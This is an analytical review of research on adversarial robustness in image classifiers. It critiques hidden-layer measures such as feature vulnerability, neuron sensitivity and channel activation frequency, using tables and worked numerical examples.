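Madaan and colleagues hypothesise that distortion of the hidden features is the "leading cause" of adversarial vulnerability. They reason that if any layer removed the perturbation completely, the prediction wouldn't change. This is correct, because the later layers would receive the same input as for the clean image. But it shows only that an error requires some distortion in every hidden layer, not that more distortion produces more errors. It also fits poorly with averaging over layers, because a single layer that blocks the perturbation is enough to make a network robust, even if the layers before it change so much that the average is high.

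So whether networks with lower averages are more robust is an empirical question. Madaan and colleagues compared eight kinds of network, using VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and the small network LeNet on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They attacked the networks with 40 steps of PGD, at an epsilon of 0.03 of the pixel range on CIFAR-10 (just under 8/255) and 0.3 on MNIST.

| Network | CIFAR-10 vulnerability | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | MNIST vulnerability | MNIST robust accuracy |
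|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.077 | 13.8% | 0.129 | 0.0% |
| Pruned, without adversarial training | 0.037 | 14.3% | 0.091 | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained, with weights pruned | 0.034 | 47.4% | 0.041 | 88.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.050 | 49.9% | 0.045 | 88.0% |
| Adversarially trained Bayesian network | 0.267 | 51.9% | 0.364 | 88.4% |
| TRADES | 0.045 | 52.1% | 0.037 | 89.7% |
| Adversarially trained from a pretrained network | 0.041 | 52.3% | 0.412 | 88.3% |
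| The authors' method (ANP-VS) | 0.019 | 56.2% | 0.017 | 91.3% |

Pruning removes channels or weights from a network. A Bayesian network stores a range of plausible values for each weight and draws from it at random. ANP-VS combines adversarial training with pruning and a penalty on vulnerability.

Some rows fit the hypothesis well. Ordinary adversarial training lowers vulnerability and raises robust accuracy on both datasets, and ANP-VS has the lowest vulnerability and the highest accuracy. The paper attributes the method's robustness directly to the lower vulnerability.

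Other rows are hard to reconcile with that. On CIFAR-10, pruning alone halved the standard network's vulnerability but raised its robust accuracy by only half a point, which is within the variation between runs. The pruned network has lower vulnerability than the adversarially trained one, yet it correctly classifies less than a third as many attacked images. The Bayesian network has more than three times the standard network's vulnerability and nearly four times its robust accuracy. On MNIST, the network that started from a pretrained one has the highest vulnerability of all, but it correctly classifies 88.3% of attacked images, while the standard network classifies none correctly.

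Ranking the eight networks by vulnerability and by robust accuracy gives a Spearman correlation of −0.31 on CIFAR-10, −0.63 on MNIST and −0.67 on CIFAR-100. A perfect score would give −1. With only eight networks, a correlation has to be beyond about −0.74 to pass the usual test of significance, and none of these is. ANP-VS is the only network whose training pushed this score down. Without it, the correlations are 0.04, −0.45 and −0.50, respectively.

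### Separating the penalty from the pruning

Correlations across such different networks can't establish causation, but Madaan and colleagues also tested the two parts of their method separately. The results below are for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Vulnerability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.050 | 49.9% |
| With the vulnerability penalty | 0.024 | 51.5% |
| With pruning | 0.022 | 55.6% |
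| With both | 0.016 | 56.2% |

The penalty halved vulnerability and raised robustness by 1.7 points. Pruning lowered vulnerability by nearly the same amount but raised robustness by 5.8 points. If the robustness came from lower vulnerability, the two gains should have been about equal. The paper describes the pruning as removing features with high distortion, but the pruning's training formula contains no vulnerability term. It selects channels by the loss on adversarial images and favors keeping few of them. Most of pruning's gain therefore seems to come from something the average vulnerability doesn't measure.

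The penalty still helped, with a gain close to the 2.2 points that Zhang and colleagues obtained by stabilising sensitive channels. Limiting how much hidden features change has now helped a little in two experiments.

Small differences in vulnerability don't mean much here. The full method has a vulnerability of 0.016 in this comparison and 0.019 in the main one, although the accuracies are identical. On MNIST the two figures are 0.011 and 0.017.

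The accuracy figures also need caution. Standard networks usually get almost everything wrong under PGD at this epsilon (the VGG-16 of Zhang and colleagues scored 0.1%), but this one scored 13.8%, and still 13.7% after 1,000 steps. The attack may have worked poorly on this network, in which case a different attack would do better. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) say that evaluation with a single attack is often unreliable, and recommend AutoAttack, in *Adversarial Pruning*, their survey and benchmark of methods that prune networks while keeping them robust. ANP-VS isn't among the 26 methods they list. The gap between 14% and 50% is surely real, but I would put less weight on the order of the networks between 47% and 56%.

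### Ten times the score, the same predictions

One reason the average misleads is that it depends on the scale of the activations, which can change without any effect on the predictions. For any positive number $\alpha$, a ReLU satisfies

$$\max(\alpha x, 0) = \alpha \max(x, 0) .$$

Multiplying all of a layer's weights and biases by ten makes its activations after the ReLU ten times as large, on clean and adversarial images alike. Dividing the next layer's weights by ten then gives that layer the same sums as before, so the network's prediction for every image is unchanged. The rescaling makes the first layer's vulnerability ten times as high but leaves the network exactly as robust as it was.

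In the four-channel network, the average rises from 1.175 to 11.75, while the weights shrink to 0.1, 0.05, −0.6 and 0. The margin still falls from 3.9 to −0.1.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) had already used this symmetry to argue against judging a network by how flat its loss is around the trained weights, because rescaling changes the flatness but not the network's behaviour. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) describes a version of the symmetry in which each neuron can have its own scaling factor. This version affects channel rankings as well as averages. Multiplying only channel 3's output by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten raises its neuron sensitivity from 0.5 to 5.0. This moves the channel from last place to first and nearly doubles the network's average, to 2.3.

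Batch normalisation removes only part of this freedom. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that rescaling the weights just before a batch normalisation step does not affect anything after it, because the normalisation cancels the change. However, making the step's learned multiplier and added constant ten times as large still makes the channel's output ten times as large. Madaan and colleagues used batch normalisation in their VGG-16, so the objection still applies to features measured after that step.

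Two networks with the same architecture and training procedure may well end up with similar activation scales, but the comparison above mixes very different procedures. On MNIST, the network that started from a pretrained one has nine times the vulnerability of the ordinary adversarially trained network, although their robust accuracies are within 0.3 points. Larger activations would easily explain this, but confirming it would require the sizes of the clean activations. Random sampling could also explain the Bayesian network's vulnerability, because its features would have differed even without an attack if its clean and adversarial runs used different draws of the weights.

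Training can also reduce a penalty on absolute change by scaling down a network's activations and enlarging the next layer's weights, without making the network any more robust. Li, Chen and colleagues warned about this in *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018), two years before the vulnerability penalty appeared. This shrinkage could account for some of the fall from 0.050 to 0.024, which would help explain why halving the score gained so little.

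### Pruned channels count as stable

Pruning also lowers the average, because a removed channel outputs zero on every image and so its change is zero. This follows from the arithmetic whichever channels are removed, though Madaan and colleagues present it as a reason why sparse networks are robust.

Removing channels 2 and 4 from the example cuts the average from 1.175 to 0.375. The network still gets the adversarial image wrong, by a slightly larger margin than before (−0.6). Removing channel 3 instead raises the adversarial margin to 3.5, so the network classifies the image correctly, but the average falls only to 1.05. If the average covers only the three remaining channels, it rises to 1.4.

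The effect in the real networks could be large. Pruning without adversarial training set about 76% of the units in the CIFAR-10 network to zero. If every layer had lost the same share, an overall average change of 0.037 would mean an average of about 0.15 for the surviving units, twice the standard network's 0.077. The same calculation for ANP-VS gives about 0.08, which is higher than the 0.050 of ordinary adversarial training.

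These figures are rough because pruning is very uneven. In the CIFAR-100 network pruned without adversarial training, the first layer kept 62 of its 64 channels and the tenth kept 18 of 512. Averaging over all 512 makes the change in those 18 look 28 times smaller than it is. Reporting the average over surviving channels alongside the average over all channels would show how much of the improvement is due to the pruned channels' zeros.

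### Measures that remove the scale

Li and colleagues dealt with the scale problem by applying batch normalisation throughout the network and measuring the squared change in the normalised values. Each channel then has a variance of about one over ordinary images, so neither rescaling a layer nor rescaling a single channel affects the result, provided the measurement comes before the learned multiplier. (Dividing by a single unit's normal spread, as a later score does, has much the same effect.)

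The comparison covered a standard network, a network trained on single-step adversarial images, and a network trained with an added penalty on the normalised change. In that order, the change under PGD fell and robust accuracy rose, from 2.6% to 10.4% to 34.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 0% to 6.1% to 91.7% on MNIST. These results support a link between stable features and robustness better than the unnormalised averages do, and shrinking the activations can't explain them. However, the comparison included only three networks per dataset, one of which was trained to lower the measure.

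Another option is to divide by the size of the clean output. Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022), in *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*, did this for whole layers:

$$\frac{\lVert \phi_l(x) - \phi_l(\hat{x})\rVert_F}{\lVert \phi_l(x)\rVert_F} .$$

Here $\phi_l(x)$ is the whole output of layer $l$ on the clean image, $\hat{x}$ is the adversarial image, and the bars with subscript $F$ stand for the square root of the sum of squares. The ratio is close to the sensitivity ratio of Zhang and colleagues, but has one value per layer. It stays the same if the whole layer is multiplied by ten, but not if a single channel is, because that channel then dominates the sums. In the example, the ratio is 0.59, and rescaling channel 3 alone raises it to 1.25 without changing any prediction.

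Khalooei and colleagues then penalised this ratio in the layer where it was highest. For an adversarially trained VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, they report a total improvement of 8.52 points summed over clean images and four attack strengths, an average of 1.7 points each. At an epsilon of 0.03, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%. The test used a single-step attack, which is much weaker than PGD.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, takes a different approach. It compares the pattern of similarities between images before and after the attack. If $X$ and $Y$ hold a layer's clean and adversarial activations, with one row per image and each column shifted to an average of zero, the linear version is

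$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F \,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F} .$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 when two sets of activations have the same pattern of similarities between inputs. Multiplying a whole layer's activations by ten leaves CKA unchanged, because its numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) gives this invariance as one reason for using CKA. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) used CKA to compare clean and adversarial activations under several training schemes, and found them very similar in adversarially trained networks and clearly different in standard ones. This broad contrast is therefore unlikely to be an effect of overall scale.

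CKA can't replace a channel score because it gives one value for a whole layer. It can also miss harmful changes. If an attack shifted a channel by the same amount on every image, CKA would remove the shift when it subtracted the channel's average, and would stay at 1 even if every prediction had changed. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), which compares the hidden layers of different networks on the same images, also reports that, by some measures, two networks had more similar activations on images where their predictions disagreed than on images where they agreed.

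### Comparing defended networks in the 2021 framework

Pu, Song and Wang (2025) report in *NCCR* that a newer whole-network score based on changes in neurons assesses robustness well. However, a score can look good simply because the sample consists almost entirely of fragile standard networks and robust adversarially trained ones. A score is most useful if it can also rank several defended networks correctly.

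The evaluation framework of Guo and colleagues doesn't combine the layer averages into one number. This is probably wise, because an average over the whole network would hide a large jump between consecutive layers. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measured the change at every layer for 12 combinations of dataset and network, and found that the largest such jump often accounted for most of the total growth.

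In the first version of the framework, the networks were WideResNet-28s trained on CIFAR-10. Under PGD with an epsilon of 0.03, accuracy was 0.0% for the standard network, 26.2% for single-step adversarial training, 37.7% for PGD training and 47.7% for TRADES. As with the ResNets in the later version, the structural measures mostly followed robust accuracy, but Guo and colleagues singled out TRADES as weak on neuron sensitivity. The exception is more serious in the first version because TRADES was the most robust network by ten percentage points.

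The TRADES penalty does not directly constrain hidden-layer activations, so a TRADES network could be robust and still have channels that change a lot under attack. Madaan and colleagues found instead that, in their networks, TRADES had lower vulnerability than ordinary adversarial training on all three datasets. Both groups measured absolute change, on different architectures, so differences in activation scale may explain the disagreement. Measuring normalised changes in both sets of networks would test this.

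## Channel activation magnitude and frequency

Neuron sensitivity and feature vulnerability both use the absolute size of a change, so they don't show whether an attack raised or lowered a channel's activation. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) tracked the direction of the change. They recorded the pooled activations of the 512 channels in the penultimate layer, both on clean test images and on the same images after 20 steps of PGD. The models were standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 and VGG16, all trained on CIFAR-10.

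A channel's magnitude is its average pooled activation over a set of images. Its frequency is the number of those images for which its pooled activation is more than 1% of the largest activation among the 512 channels. Channels with the same magnitude can have very different frequencies. Suppose the largest activation in the layer is 5, so the threshold is 0.05. A channel that outputs 5 on one image in fifty and zero on the rest has a magnitude of 0.1, the same as a channel that outputs 0.1 on every image, but the first exceeds the threshold on 2% of images and the second on all of them.

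### Higher magnitudes and rarely used channels

In both standard networks, magnitudes were generally higher for adversarial images than for clean ones. Adversarial training closed most of this gap.

Bai and colleagues measured activation frequency separately for each class. Their main plots cover ResNet-18 and the 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images of aeroplanes, with channels ranked from most to least often active on clean images. In the standard network, the attack made the frequencies more even. Channels that were active for most clean aeroplanes were activated less often, and rarely active channels were activated much more often. In the adversarially trained network, the clean and adversarial frequencies were similar for most channels, but adversarial images still activated many of the channels ranked roughly 350 to 500. Thresholds of 0.5% and 5% gave the same general pattern.

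The results on other datasets were similar. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the channels that adversarial images often activated ranked 200 to 500 in the standard network and 250 to 400 in the adversarially trained one. On 5,900 ImageNet photographs of dogs, clean and adversarial activation frequencies were closer in an adversarially trained ResNet-152 than in a standard one, but the adversarially trained network's channels still activated more often under attack. Bai and colleagues conclude that adversarial training corrects the high magnitudes but not the activity in rarely used channels.

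They present all this as plots, without summary figures, so it is hard to say how large the remaining activity is. Yan and colleagues repeated both measurements on ResNet-18 with the same 1% threshold and gave a few numbers. In their adversarially trained network, about 150 channels between places 350 and 512 had much higher activations on adversarial images than on clean ones. For aeroplanes, the channels from place 300 onwards were on more than 40% of the time, with average activations above a tenth of the layer's largest. The match with Bai and colleagues' range of 350 to 500 is partly a coincidence, because Yan and colleagues ordered the channels by their weights for the true class. (Those weights also determine whether the extra activity hurts the true class, which frequency can't show.)

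### Why a disturbance raises activations

Earlier evidence suggests that the magnitudes may be higher because attacks widen the distribution of values entering the ReLUs. *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations* (2019) examined these values in networks trained on MNIST. PGD made their distribution much wider in the top two layers of a standard network, while the clean and adversarial distributions stayed similar in an adversarially trained network.

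Widening the distribution of a channel's values before the ReLU is enough to raise its average output. Pushing a negative value further down leaves the output at zero, while pushing it up may switch the channel on. For example, if the values follow a bell curve, an attack that increases their standard deviation from 1 to 1.25 without moving the centre raises the average output.

| Centre of the curve | Share of values above zero, clean to adversarial | Average output, clean to adversarial | Rise in average |
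|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (rarely on) | 16% to 21% | 0.083 to 0.150 | 80% |
| +1 (usually on) | 84% to 79% | 1.083 to 1.150 | 6% |

Average output rises in both channels, and the rarely used one activates more often and the frequently used one less often. Bai and colleagues saw the same changes in standard networks. The calculation ignores pooling over positions, and real attacks surely push some channels in particular directions. Still, the curves alone are not evidence that an attack targets the rarely used channels, because a disturbance with no preferred direction would produce the same pattern.

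The order of the channels in the frequency plots also contributes to the evening out. If a channel activates on none or all of the clean images, any change in its frequency must be toward the middle. Measuring the frequencies on images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation would show how much of the effect is specific to attacks.

### Sorting and scaling the curves

Bai and colleagues sorted the channels in the magnitude plots from highest to lowest, but they don't say whether the clean and adversarial curves share one order. If they sorted each curve separately, the 100th position may be a different channel on each curve, so the gap between the curves there may not show the change in any one channel. For example, if an attack lowers one channel from 5 to 1 and raises another from 1 to 5, the two sorted curves are identical even though both channels changed by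 4.

The frequency plots don't have this problem, because both curves follow the order for clean images. Yan and colleagues also used a single order for both curves. So the finding that some channels stay too active after adversarial training doesn't depend on sorting.

Scaling could also affect the magnitude plots. Yan and colleagues divided the average activations by their largest value, and Bai and colleagues' magnitudes also run from 0 to 1, which suggests they did something similar. If the clean and adversarial averages were each divided by their own maximum, the curves would show each channel's activation relative to the strongest channel. In the four-channel example, the pooled activations are 4, 1, 0.1 and 1 on the clean image and 3, 1, 0.6 and 2.2 on the adversarial one. Dividing the clean values by 4 and the adversarial values by 3 gives 1, 0.25, 0.025 and 0.25 for the clean image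 and 1, 0.33, 0.2 and 0.73 for the adversarial one. Channel 1 now appears unchanged, although it fell by a quarter, and channel 2 appears to have risen by a third, although it stayed the same. A higher adversarial curve could then mean partly that the strongest channels had weakened.

The plots also can't confirm Bai and colleagues' statement that adversarial training narrows the gap by lowering the activations of adversarial images. Confirming it would require comparing activation sizes between two separately trained networks, whose scales may differ.

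### Averages instead of paired shifts

Magnitude and frequency both summarise the clean images and the adversarial images separately, then compare the two summaries. Neuron sensitivity compares each image with its own adversarial version. For a channel $k$ with neuron sensitivity $\sigma_k$, the quantities are related by

$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(F_k(x'_i)-F_k(x_i)\big)\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|F_k(x'_i)-F_k(x_i)\big| \;\le\; \sigma_k .$$

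The left side is the gap in magnitude before any scaling, and the middle is the average absolute change in pooled activation. The left side can be smaller than the middle because increases on some images cancel decreases on others. The middle can be smaller than the neuron sensitivity because increases at some positions within a map cancel decreases at others. A large gap in magnitude therefore guarantees a neuron sensitivity at least as large, but neuron sensitivity can also be large when the gap is small.

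Suppose a test set has 100 cats and 100 dogs. One channel outputs 2 for every cat and 0 for every dog, and another does the reverse. An attack swaps the two channels' outputs on every image, so the network classifies every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat. Both channels have changed by 2 on every image, but each still has an average magnitude of 1 and is still active on 100 of the 200 images. Measuring cats alone would reveal the change, which is a good reason to measure one class at a time, as Bai and colleagues did for frequency.

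So when adversarial training closes the magnitude gap, that is weaker evidence of stable channels than the lower neuron sensitivity that Zhang and colleagues measured. The two findings are consistent, since low sensitivity keeps the gap small.

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) compared which ReLUs were on for a CIFAR-10 test image before and after adding random noise. More ReLUs kept their on/off state in an adversarially trained network than in a standard one. Adversarial training made no difference when the noise was added to random inputs instead of real images. The result supports the idea that adversarial training stabilises the on/off pattern, although random noise is a much milder test than an attack.

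### Whose channels are the rarely used ones?

Bai and colleagues call the rarely used channels redundant and non-robust because they matter less for predicting a given class. But a channel that rarely activates for aeroplanes may be essential for ships. If an attack makes the network classify an aeroplane as a ship, we would expect some ship channels to activate. Across 1,000 aeroplanes that the network now assigns to several classes, activation frequencies would therefore be more even, even if every channel were working as usual for the predicted class.

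A fairer comparison would compare adversarial aeroplane images that the network classifies as ships with clean ship images. Channels that activate for these aeroplanes but not for clean ships would be better candidates for a weakness that only attacks exploit.

### What pooling hides

In the four-channel example, the pooled changes for channels 1 to 4 are −1, 0, +0.5 and +1.2. Channel 2 has the highest neuron sensitivity but shows no pooled change. This is harmless just before the classifier, where Bai and colleagues took their measurements.

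In earlier layers, average pooling can hide important changes. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) displayed the feature maps of adversarial images and found activity in regions with no relevant content. If activity rises in the background and falls on the object, the average may barely change.

### The 1% threshold

All four channels in the example are on in both images. The threshold is 0.04 for the clean image and 0.03 for the adversarial one, so even channel 3, with a clean activation of 0.1, counts as on. No channel's frequency changes, even though the prediction does. With a threshold of 5%, channel 3 would be off for the clean image (0.1 against a threshold of 0.2) and on for the adversarial one (0.6 against 0.15), so frequency would identify the channel that contributes most to the changed prediction.

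Rescaling a single channel has a similar effect, though it needn't change any prediction. If channel 1's output becomes ten times as large, the 1% threshold rises to 0.4 for the clean image and 0.3 for the adversarial one, so channel 3 now counts as switched on by the attack. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing frequencies across networks because the threshold depends on the activations. They write that within one network, closer clean and adversarial frequencies mean better robustness.

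A weakness of that rule is that a channel that is always on can't change its frequency, however much its output shifts. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, looked for such channels by counting the feature maps that were active at 95% or more of their positions for every image in a dataset. Adversarially trained networks had more of them than standard ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in all the architectures tested, and the number mostly grew with the epsilon used in training. Some of the agreement between clean and adversarial frequencies after adversarial training may therefore come from channels that are on for every image. Activity under attack also isn't necessarily a result of the attack, so it has to be compared with the same channels' activity on clean images.

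Bai and colleagues used their observations to develop a training method that weakens channels with little learned importance for the class. In their tests, the method raised an adversarially trained ResNet-18's final accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.90% to 44.74%. But Yan and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 44.00% to 42.70% under a shortened AutoAttack, with a similar drop when PGD targeted the added component directly.

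### On/off patterns in a gated network

*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) studies on/off patterns in a deep linearly gated network, which separates them from the rest of the computation. A ReLU can be thought of as a gate that lets positive values through and blocks all others. One part of the network, the feature network, only determines which gates are open. A second part, the value network, passes values through the open gates and produces the prediction. An attacker can therefore change the prediction only by changing which gates are open.

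In a version with four fully connected layers of 128 units, they checked whether each gate flipped between an image and its adversarial version. Fewer images flipped each gate in the adversarially trained network than in the standard one, on both MNIST and Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). This is a paired comparison under a real attack, so averaging can't explain the difference. But the adversarially trained MNIST network classified only 66.4% of clean digits correctly, against 97.7% for the standard one.

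Their convolutional version, which is closer to the networks of Bai and colleagues, has four layers of 128 filters, followed by average pooling and a classification layer. They used it to measure how much the gates opened by two classes overlap, with one gate at each position of each channel. For each gate, they counted the images of each class that opened it and divided the smaller count by the sum of the two. They then averaged this ratio over all gates except those that few images opened.

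If 600 images of one class and 300 of another open a gate, the formula gives 300/900, or 33%. A class compared with itself would score 50%, but the published tables give 100%, so the calculation must have differed from the printed formula. Either doubling the result or dividing by the larger count instead of the sum would give 100%.

The tables cover 35 of the 45 class pairs in each dataset. The overlaps below are averages over those pairs, and the accuracies are under 40 steps of PGD at an epsilon of 0.3.

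| Dataset and network | Overlap, clean | Overlap, adversarial | Rise | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 72.8 | 81.4 | 8.6 | 98.4% | 0.05% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 78.4 | 81.6 | 3.1 | 97.5% | 78.9% |
| Fashion MNIST, standard | 57.4 | 72.3 | 14.9 | 88.9% | 0% |
| Fashion MNIST, adversarially trained | 74.6 | 80.2 | 5.6 | 67.8% | 49.8% |

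Attacks usually make classes share more gates, and the rise is usually smaller after adversarial training. Rao and colleagues state that overlap increases for every pair of classes, but for the digits 3 and 8 in the standard network, it falls from 81.4 to 75.7. In six of the 35 MNIST pairs, overlap rises more in the adversarially trained network than in the standard one.

They regard keeping this overlap low during an attack as a key feature of adversarial training. But on average, the two MNIST networks have almost the same overlap under attack, and on Fashion MNIST the adversarially trained network has more. Its overlap rises less partly because it starts higher, perhaps because more of its gates are open for every class, as Carletti and colleagues' always-active maps would suggest. The higher start leaves less room to rise, but it doesn't explain the whole difference. On MNIST, the attack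 closes 32% of the gap between the starting overlap and 100 in the standard network, and 15% in the adversarially trained one. On Fashion MNIST, the figures are 35% and 22%. Adversarial training therefore seems to limit how much an attack changes the gates, but the amount of overlap doesn't determine whether the network classifies an image correctly.

This partly supports the frequency finding. If attacks switch on channels that a class rarely uses, its gates should look more like those of other classes, and they do. Adversarial training reduces the change without removing it, which also fits. But overlap can rise without any new gate opening. In the earlier example, if the attack cut the count of 600 to 300, the two classes would match perfectly on that gate. The measure also combines all four layers and every position, so it can't confirm that a particular group of channels in the penultimate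 layer stays too active.

Rao and colleagues also generated images designed to open the gates that were open for more than 90% of a class's adversarial images but not for its clean ones. The generated images did not look like a recognisable digit or garment for either network. This is slight evidence against the idea that the extra activity is simply another class's normal pattern. The evidence is weak because an attack may cause one class's images to be misclassified as several other classes, and a gate that belonged to just one of those would rarely be open for more than 90% of the images.

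## Channels that count for and against the correct class

Activation size and frequency don't show whether a change in a channel helps or harms the correct answer. Yan and colleagues added this information by giving each channel a sign. They define a channel's relevance to a class as the gradient of the class score with respect to the channel's activation, that is, how fast the score rises as the activation rises. To calculate it, they consider adding the same small amount $\delta_k$ to every position of channel $k$'s feature map:

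$$g_k^c = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial \delta_k}\right|_{\delta_k = 0} .$$

In the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18, adding $\delta_k$ to channel $k$ at every position raises the channel's pooled activation by $\delta_k$ and the score of class $c$ by $w_k^c \delta_k$. The channel's relevance to class $c$ is therefore its final-layer weight, $w_k^c$. A channel is positively relevant if its relevance to the true class is above zero, and negatively relevant otherwise. Raising the activation of a channel with a negative weight for the true class lowers that class's score.

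In earlier layers, the gradient accurately predicts only the effect of tiny changes in activation. Suppose a later ReLU outputs $\max(a - 1, 0)$, where $a$ is a channel's activation. At $a = 0.5$ the gradient is zero, but an attack that raises $a$ to 3 raises the output to 2. Yan and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained networks only at the penultimate layer, where a channel's weight gives the exact effect of any change in its activation on the class score.

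### Which channels the attack raises

One study compared a standard ResNet-18 with an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10. For each network, it plotted every channel's average activation on clean images and on the same images after 20 steps of PGD, with the channels ordered by their weight for the class.

The standard network had a robust accuracy of 0%. Clean images mainly activated its positively relevant channels, while the attack increased the activation of negatively relevant ones. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms*, Yan (2022) adds that the attack also left positively relevant channels under-activated, and that adversarial training corrects both problems. The adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 46.6%, and its clean and adversarial profiles were much closer. The roughly 150 channels that remained over-activated were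 negatively relevant.

The result for the standard network was almost inevitable because the margin is a weighted sum of activations. An attack can only make a correct prediction wrong by lowering the activations of channels that favour the true class over a rival, raising the activations of channels that favour the rival, or both.

The over-activation that survives adversarial training is more informative, since it could have disappeared from most channels and persisted in a few. Yan and colleagues say that it lowers the true class's score, which must be right for channels with negative weights, but they don't calculate by how much. The amount depends on each channel's rise in activation multiplied by its weight, so 150 channels with weights just below zero might lower the score less than one with a strongly negative weight.

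A channel that counts against one class usually counts for another. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, attacked standard networks to make them predict a chosen wrong class. The penultimate activations moved almost exactly to the target class's usual average. This supports the suspicion that many of the "rarely used" channels that attacks switch on are ones another class ordinarily uses. The experiment used training images and networks trained long after they fit those images perfectly, so activations for test images may not move as close to the target class's average.

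### Splitting the lost margin among the channels

The earlier split of the example's lost margin among its channels works for any network with a linear final layer. If $F_k$ and $F'_k$ are the pooled activations before and after the attack, then

$$\Delta\,\text{margin} = \sum_k \left(w_k^{\text{true}} - w_k^{\text{rival}}\right)\left(F'_k - F_k\right) ,$$

and each term is one channel's contribution to the change. The split is exact as long as the rival stays the same. If the strongest rival changes during the attack, the natural choice is the class that wins afterwards.

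So far, the four-channel example has included only the difference between each channel's two weights. The table below lists one possible pair of weights for each channel.

| Channel | Neuron sensitivity | Change in pooled activation | Weight for true class | Weight for rival | Change in true class's score | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
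| 3 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +7 | +0.5 | −3 |
| 4 | 1.2 | +1.2 | −2 | −2 | −2.4 | 0 |

The split again puts most of the damage on channel 3, the least sensitive of the four.

Unlike neuron sensitivity, these contributions stay the same when a channel's output grows and its final weights shrink to match. But multiplying every final weight by ten multiplies all the contributions by ten, so comparisons between networks should use each channel's share of the loss.

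### Why the rival's weights matter

Yan and colleagues judge channels by their weights for the true class alone. In the example, this would identify the wrong channel. Channel 4 has a negative weight and rises under attack, so it looks like an over-activated, negatively relevant channel, but it lowers the true class's score and the rival's by the same 2.4. Channel 3 is positively relevant, and its rise increases the true class's score by 0.5, but it causes most of the error because it increases the rival's score by 3.5.

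The sign of a true-class weight is also partly arbitrary. Adding the same number to a channel's weights for all classes changes every class score by the same amount, so predictions stay the same, but it can turn a negatively relevant channel into a positively relevant one. Yan and colleagues trained with weight decay, which shrinks the weights and so pulls each channel's average weight across classes towards zero. A positive weight then roughly means that the channel favours the true class over the average class. For a picture of a cat, the channel may not favour "cat" over "dog", the most likely wrong prediction, because the average also includes classes such as ships and trucks.

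Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, provide evidence that the difference between class scores matters in real networks. They changed the pixels of ImageNet photographs by up to 0.003 of their range and tested nine networks. Following the gradient of the true class's score mainly raised that score, as did following a gradient that contrasted the true class with all the other classes equally. Subtracting the gradient of the strongest rival's score instead raised accuracy. They changed pixels rather than channels, but the prediction depends on the difference between scores in both cases.

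Under 20 steps of PGD, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 ranked the true class first for 46.62% of images and in the top two for 71.71%. In 47% of the errors, therefore, only one class scored above the true class. The relevant quantity for these errors is the difference between the two classes' weights.

A channel's contribution also depends on the size of that weight difference. If channel 3's difference were −1 instead of −6, the same shift would subtract only 0.5 points and the network would still answer correctly. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) argues that the usual final layer causes part of the vulnerability. Wang replaced it in a ResNet-34 with a layer that picks the class whose centre is nearest to the activations. Without adversarial training, this network remained highly accurate on CIFAR-10 under a very small perturbation that made the ordinary network's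 accuracy collapse.

Wang's explanation is that the same shift usually changes the distance to a class centre by a smaller proportion than it changes a weighted sum. But this again considers one class at a time. With class centres $\mu_t$ and $\mu_r$ for the true class and the rival, the new layer chooses between them by the sign of

$$\lVert F - \mu_r\rVert^2 - \lVert F - \mu_t\rVert^2 = 2\,(\mu_t - \mu_r)\cdot F + \text{constant} ,$$

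which is itself a weighted sum of the channels. The distance formula alone therefore can't explain the gain. The network may have learned different features or better-placed weights, or the attack may have worked less well against the new layer.

### Robust cars and fragile cats

Adversarial training doesn't protect all classes equally. In the network that Yan and colleagues trained, 69.0% of attacked automobile images kept the correct label, compared with only 16.7% of attacked cat images. They explain the difference by how well channel activations align with the weights for the correct class. The most active channels for automobiles also tend to have the largest weights for "automobile", while the most active channels for cats rank between 26th and 125th by their weight for "cat".

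Results from two classes in one architecture can suggest this explanation but not establish it. Almost any of the many differences between cats and cars would fit the two accuracy figures equally well. Yan also shows aeroplanes, ships and frogs, but only when comparing adversarially trained networks with and without an added defence. Measuring alignment for all ten classes in several networks would show whether it correlates with robust accuracy.

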